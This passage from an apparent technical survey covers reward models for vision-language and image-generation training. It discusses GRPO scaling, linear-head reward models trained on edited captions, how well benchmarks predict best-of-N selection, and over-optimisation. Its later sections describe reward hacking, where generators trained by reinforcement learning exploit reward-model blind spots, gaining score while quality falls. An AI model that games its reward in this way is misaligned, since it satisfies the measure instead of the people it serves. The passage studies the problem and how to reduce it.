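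Doubling the scores doesn't affect GRPO, because GRPO divides them by their standard deviation, which also doubles. In methods that don't rescale the scores, doubling them strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

In the last row, B is still the second-best answer, but its advantage has fallen from 0.53 to −0.28, so reinforcement learning now makes it less likely. The Bradley-Terry loss constrains the gaps between scores through the preference probabilities, but as earlier sections showed, the gaps also depend on which pairs the annotators compared and how easily they could tell the answers apart.

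### When the order is right and the spacing isn't

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure how spread out the scores are by reward variance, the variance of the scores across the answers a policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies the lower bound on this time by ten.

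A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy very slowly if its scores are close together. A reward model that scores one excellent answer far above the rest can raise true quality faster, even if it ranks all the others wrongly. The variance of the scores also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one policy may give nearly equal scores to another policy's answers. The theorem assumes exact gradients, but Razin and colleagues report consistent results in experiments on text models of up to 8 billion parameters.

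Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, enlarges the updates when scores are close together, but also enlarges the noise. If four nearly identical images score 3.01, 3.00, 3.00 and 2.99, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The top image gets a stronger push for a lead of 0.01 than A got for a one-point lead. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this an illusory advantage and blames it for much of the reward hacking in image generation.

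Their method replaces the scores with win rates. The pairwise judge UnifiedReward-Think compares the images in a group two at a time, and the reward for each image is the share of comparisons it wins. The researchers used these rewards to train the image generator FLUX.1-dev and tested it on UniGenBench, their own benchmark of how well images follow detailed prompts. The generator scored 61.3 before training, 63.6 after training with UnifiedReward's pointwise scores, and 69.5 after training with win rates.

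The explanation is less convincing than the result. If a judge ranks four images without ties or cycles, the win rates are always 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however small the differences between the images. So win rates alone don't stop GRPO from amplifying small differences. The gain may come from the judge, which compares both images directly and generates written reasoning. Converting the pointwise model's scores into win rates would show how much the win-rate format contributes.

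### A reward model trained on edited captions

The evidence that benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide to usefulness comes mainly from *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. Li, Fan and colleagues freeze a Qwen3-VL backbone and train only a linear head, whose input is the hidden state averaged over the response's tokens. The head has 2,048 weights in the 2-billion-parameter version.

A program generates the training pairs without annotators, and it made 22,000 of them in ten seconds. The chosen response is a caption from PixMo, a public collection of captioned images, and the rejected response is usually an altered copy of that caption. For example, "two brown horses beside a red fence" might become "two brown horses beside a blue fence". Other edits shuffle the sentences or attach the end of another caption. A small share of rejected responses are whole captions of other images.

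The head takes its input from an intermediate layer instead of the last one. The best layer was 4 below the top in the 2-billion-parameter version, 6 below in the 4-billion version, and 12 below in the 8- and 32-billion versions. On the 4-billion model, the choice of layer made a difference of 5.8 points on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, while the choice among 540 combinations of learning rate and other settings made a difference of 0.03 points. The researchers used Multimodal RewardBench to pick the layer, so the method did rely on some human labels, and the results on that benchmark aren't an independent test.

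| Judge | VL-RewardBench, overall | Multimodal RewardBench, overall | Bias pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head, 2B | 66.9 | 70.8 | 99.8 |
| Linear head, 4B | 68.0 | 72.4 | 95.1 |
| Linear head, 8B | 68.2 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| Linear head, 32B | 72.4 | 73.3 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 72.8 | 74.8 |

The largest head beats GPT-4o by 6.6 points in overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench. It does best on the hallucination category, at 81.0%, but scores 47.5% on general requests, slightly worse than guessing. Its macro average is 64.9%, compared with 62.4% for GPT-4o and about 81% for BaseReward. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the head averages 59.9% and GPT-4o 59.7%, while the head's 32-billion-parameter backbone scores 64.6% when prompted as a generative judge.

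The 2-billion-parameter head ranks nearly all of the bias pairs correctly and the 8-billion-parameter head ranks most of them incorrectly, although both were trained on the same kinds of edits. This difference reflects a length artifact. The smaller head tends to score short responses higher, with a correlation of −0.57 between score and length, while the larger head tends to score long ones higher, with a correlation of +0.44. Excluding the bias and visual question answering pairs reverses the order of the two heads, with accuracy of 60.2% for the smaller and 65.8% for the larger.

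Swapping one colour for another doesn't change a caption's length, and about two-thirds of the training pairs match in length exactly. These pairs give the head no information about whether to prefer longer or shorter captions, so it can still learn a length preference from the other comparisons, including those between captions of different images.

### What the head learns

Those cross-image comparisons arise because the loss takes pairs in groups of eight and compares every chosen caption with every rejected one. Of the 64 comparisons, 56 involve captions of different images. Li, Fan and colleagues show that for these comparisons, the best possible score for a response y to prompt x is

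s(x, y) = (1/β) × log[p(y | x) / q(y | x)] + C

Here p is the probability of y among the genuine captions, q is its probability among the rejected ones, β is a fixed scaling factor of 0.1, and C is a constant. Pukdee and colleagues derived the same density ratio for pairs from two separate sources, but here C is the same for every prompt because the loss compares captions across prompts. A score threshold would therefore have the same meaning for every prompt, though the score measures how unlike a damaged caption the response looks rather than how good it is.

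Such a score can reflect the style of its sources. The researchers tested this by training a head to score human captions above a VLM's captions of the same images. The head scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, where most answers come from models, and in best-of-N selection it picked captions with more hallucinations than random selection did.

Captions of other images make poor negatives for a related reason. If correct and incorrect captions are equally common for every topic, accuracy cancels out of the ratio, and the head learns only whether the caption is about the right subject. A negative made by editing the original caption keeps the same subject. If the original is right about a detail 90% of the time and the edit reverses that detail, the optimal margin between the right and wrong versions is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so the head learns the correct order even from imperfect captions.

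A linear head can only approximate the ideal score. With an L2 penalty, its weight vector is proportional to a weighted average of h⁺ − h⁻, where h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states of the preferred and rejected outputs. Each pair's weight is the probability the head assigns to the wrong preference. Different edits change this average and therefore produce different reward models.

### Equal accuracy, different rewards

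To test this, Li, Fan and colleagues sorted the edited captions with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They trained one 2-billion head on the quarter of edits that lowered the match score most and another on the quarter that hardly changed it, using 15,000 pairs for each.

| Test | Edits CLIP barely noticed | Edits CLIP noticed most |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7 | 60.3 |
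| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4 | 56.8 |

The heads differ by 0.6 points on one benchmark and by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. The gap on that benchmark is too small to guide a choice between them, and relying on it would overlook the larger difference.

The finding has two limitations. First, CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43% of the pairs the edit comes after that, so many of the edits it missed may be obvious ones near the end rather than subtle ones. Second, the 6.4-point gap is itself a benchmark result, from a category of VL-RewardBench, so it is better evidence against relying on one average than against benchmarks in general.

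Two policies, Qwen3-VL-2B and 8B, then generated 16 captions for each photograph, and a head selected one. The researchers measured the outcome with CHAIR, which compares the objects a caption mentions with COCO's list of the objects in the photograph. They used the version that gives the share of captions mentioning at least one absent object.

They also trained a new 2-billion head on the policies' own successes and failures. They labelled the candidates automatically, using CHAIR for captions and the answer key for questions, then paired right with wrong answers to the same prompt. This gave 3,462 pairs, 70% of them from question answering. The hallucination rates below are averages over two sets of captioning prompts and both policies.

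| How the caption was picked | Captions with an absent object | The head's VL-RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No selection, one caption written | 37.1% | |
| 8B head trained on edited captions | 39.7% | 68.2% |
| 2B head trained on the policies' verified errors | 32.1% | 61.5% |
| Perfect selection by CHAIR | 7.7% | |

The new head cut hallucination by 5.1 points, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 7.1, while the 8-billion head did slightly worse than no selection. However, the new head scored lowest of the three on VL-RewardBench, at .615, compared with .682 for the 8-billion head and .669 for the 2-billion head trained on edited captions.

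The training data may explain this. The edited captions taught a head to recognise damaged captions, and within real sets of candidates it ranked an original above a deliberately altered copy at least 93% of the time. But recognising damage isn't enough to pick the most truthful of 16 undamaged captions, which is the kind of comparison the verified pairs teach.

CHAIR supplied the captioning labels and also measured the improvement, so the experiment shows that the head learned what CHAIR rewards. A caption can score well on CHAIR by being vague or mentioning fewer objects. Li, Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that showing a general gain in accuracy would require an independent measure. A head trained without the second set of captioning prompts still cut hallucination on that set by 4.1 points, but those prompts also ask for captions of COCO photographs, and the measure was again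 CHAIR. Even on CHAIR, the verified head achieved only about a sixth of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved.

Learning from a policy's errors does not have to lower benchmark accuracy. At 4 billion parameters, a head trained first on the edited captions and then on 2,400 verified pairs scored 69.0% on VL-RewardBench, up from 68.0%. At 2 billion parameters, the starting point made no difference.

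In question answering, a majority vote beat the heads trained on edited captions on MathVista and the exam benchmark MMMU. On 500 harder questions, where the 8-billion policy was often confidently wrong, a majority vote got 66.8% right, compared with 77.6% for the 2-billion head and 74.0% for the 8-billion head. The untrained 2-billion backbone got 76.0% when the researchers ranked answers by the probability it assigned them. It scores 10 points below the 2-billion head on VL-RewardBench, but the gap here is within the margin of error.

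The researchers repeated the exercise with generated images, using an object detector as the automatic check. With 12 images for each of 160 difficult prompts, a random pick passed the check 76.5% of the time. Selecting images with an 8-billion head trained on verified pairs raised the pass rate by 5.4 points (interval 0.5 to 10.3), while using the 2-billion head trained on edited captions lowered it by 6.5 points. The detector, like CHAIR, both supplied the labels and measured the result.

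Training the policy was less successful than selecting among its outputs. Before training, 44.6% of the 2-billion policy's captions mentioned an object absent from the image. One round of DPO on its own captions and answers reduced this to 41.4% with verified pairs and 41.2% with random pairs. Pairs picked by the 8-billion head reduced it to 39.0%, but also made the captions 7% shorter.

### Why VL-RewardBench predicted best-of-N results

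*VL-RewardBench* reports what looks like the opposite, with higher-scoring judges tending to choose correct answers more often. Li, Wei and colleagues had six generative judges choose among eight answers to each question from MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. The correlation between a judge's benchmark score and the resulting accuracy was 0.946 when Qwen2-VL-7B wrote the answers and 0.914 when LLaVA-OneVision-7B did. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%, compared with 37.5% for a majority vote.

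Both findings can be true, because the judges in this study differ far more than the linear heads do. Their macro averages on VL-RewardBench range from 33.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B to 62.4% for GPT-4o. Across a range that wide, the stronger model is likely to be better at almost everything. A benchmark can separate such different models and still be useless for ranking models that are nearly equal, as the two heads sorted by CLIP are.

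Using MMMU-Pro for selection also makes the benchmark scores and selection results more likely to agree. GPT-4o can often solve an MMMU-Pro question itself and then look for the matching answer, so general ability helps with both the benchmark and the selection. Some of the benchmark's reasoning pairs also come from MMMU-Pro. Picking the most truthful of 16 similar captions is a different skill, and reward models with linear heads can't work out an answer in writing before they score.

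The sample of six judges is also very small, so the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.914. The result supports using VL-RewardBench to rule out weak judges for this kind of question. To choose between two reward models whose scores differ by a few points, a developer would do better to sample answers from the policy in question, label some of them, and see which model picks the better ones.

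### Over-optimising a learned reward

So far the policy has mostly stayed fixed. Reinforcement learning changes it to raise the score, which makes the reward model's errors more harmful.

Even best-of-N selection loses some quality because of errors in the reward model's scores. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of eight answers has an average score of 2.0 but an average quality of only 1.0, because selection favours answers that the model overrates. Picking by true quality would give an average quality of 1.4. Selecting by score still improves quality in this example, because each extra point of score brings half a point of true quality on average.

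Over-optimisation means true quality falls while the score keeps rising. It can happen when the policy starts producing a kind of output that the reward model badly overrates. Best-of-N can return only what the policy already produces, while reinforcement learning shifts the policy over hundreds or thousands of updates, towards outputs unlike anything the annotators compared. An image generator might keep making colours brighter because this raises the score, long after people stop preferring the result.

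*DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma et al., 2026) tracked this in two training runs. Its reward model uses the Bradley-Terry loss and the same training data as HPSv3, but its backbone is the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large instead of a VLM. The two models are almost equally accurate, at 85.6% and 85.4% on HPDv2 and 77.6% and 76.9% on HPDv3. The researchers used each one to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash rated images for 2,048 prompts every 60 training steps.

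| Average rating over steps 60 to 1,080 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.29 | 6.53 |
| Trained with HPSv3 | 7.18 | 6.61 |
| Trained with DiT-Reward | 7.41 | 7.02 |

In the DiT-Reward run, the reward model's score rose from −0.94 to 5.06 and was still rising after the outside ratings had peaked. By about step 1,020, both runs showed visible reward hacking, with stiff, front-facing subjects and invented details. GPT-5 rated the generator trained with HPSv3 slightly worse on average than the original generator. Both runs included a penalty for drifting from the original generator, but it evidently wasn't strong enough to prevent this.

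The two runs went wrong in different ways. HPSv3 pushed the generator towards strong contrast and saturated colours, while DiT-Reward led to muted colours, stray faces and images that followed the prompt less closely. As with the linear heads, the reward models had different preferences despite similar accuracy, here even though they were trained on the same pairs.

HPSv3's developers, Ma and colleagues, had reported less reward hacking with it than with ImageReward, PickScore or HPSv2. Both accounts may be right, because HPSv3 could reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Ma and colleagues later trained the generator Qwen-Image with HPSv3 and with its successor, HPSv3++, under the same settings. Twelve people compared the results on 100 prompts and preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time, a large effect from changing only the reward model. The comparison didn't include the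 original Qwen-Image, so it doesn't show whether either training run improved the generator.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) looked for what the reward models were missing by training the generator Janus-Pro-1B with different rewards, including HPS (an earlier human-preference score) and an object detector. Training with HPS raised aesthetic ratings but made the images match their prompts less well, and the measurements for that run collapsed soon after 1,200 steps. Every reward led to images with defects such as duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets.

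The researchers then collected 202 pairs in which only one image had such a defect. HPS scored the image without the defect higher in 108 pairs (53%), close to chance. If a reward model can't detect a defect, training a generator on its scores doesn't discourage that defect, which can become more common when it accompanies something the model rewards.

Combining HPS with the object detector reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Hong and colleagues reduced it further by adding a reward for the missing property. They prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the question of whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and used its probability of "no" as the reward, after tuning the prompt on about 200 example images. This reward was higher for the image without artifacts in 80% of the pairs. Adding it to HPS raised realism on the WISE benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, though aesthetic quality fell from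 0.61 to 0.55. Su and colleagues' CrossPairs, described earlier, also improved a generator in reinforcement learning by training its reward model to account for something it had missed.

A developer can also stop training when an outside measure stops improving, but the choice of measure matters. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2, three reward models not used in the training (ImageReward, PickScore and an aesthetic predictor) all gave its images higher scores than before. But its score on UniGenBench, which checks each requirement in the prompt separately, fell from 61.3 to 58.8.
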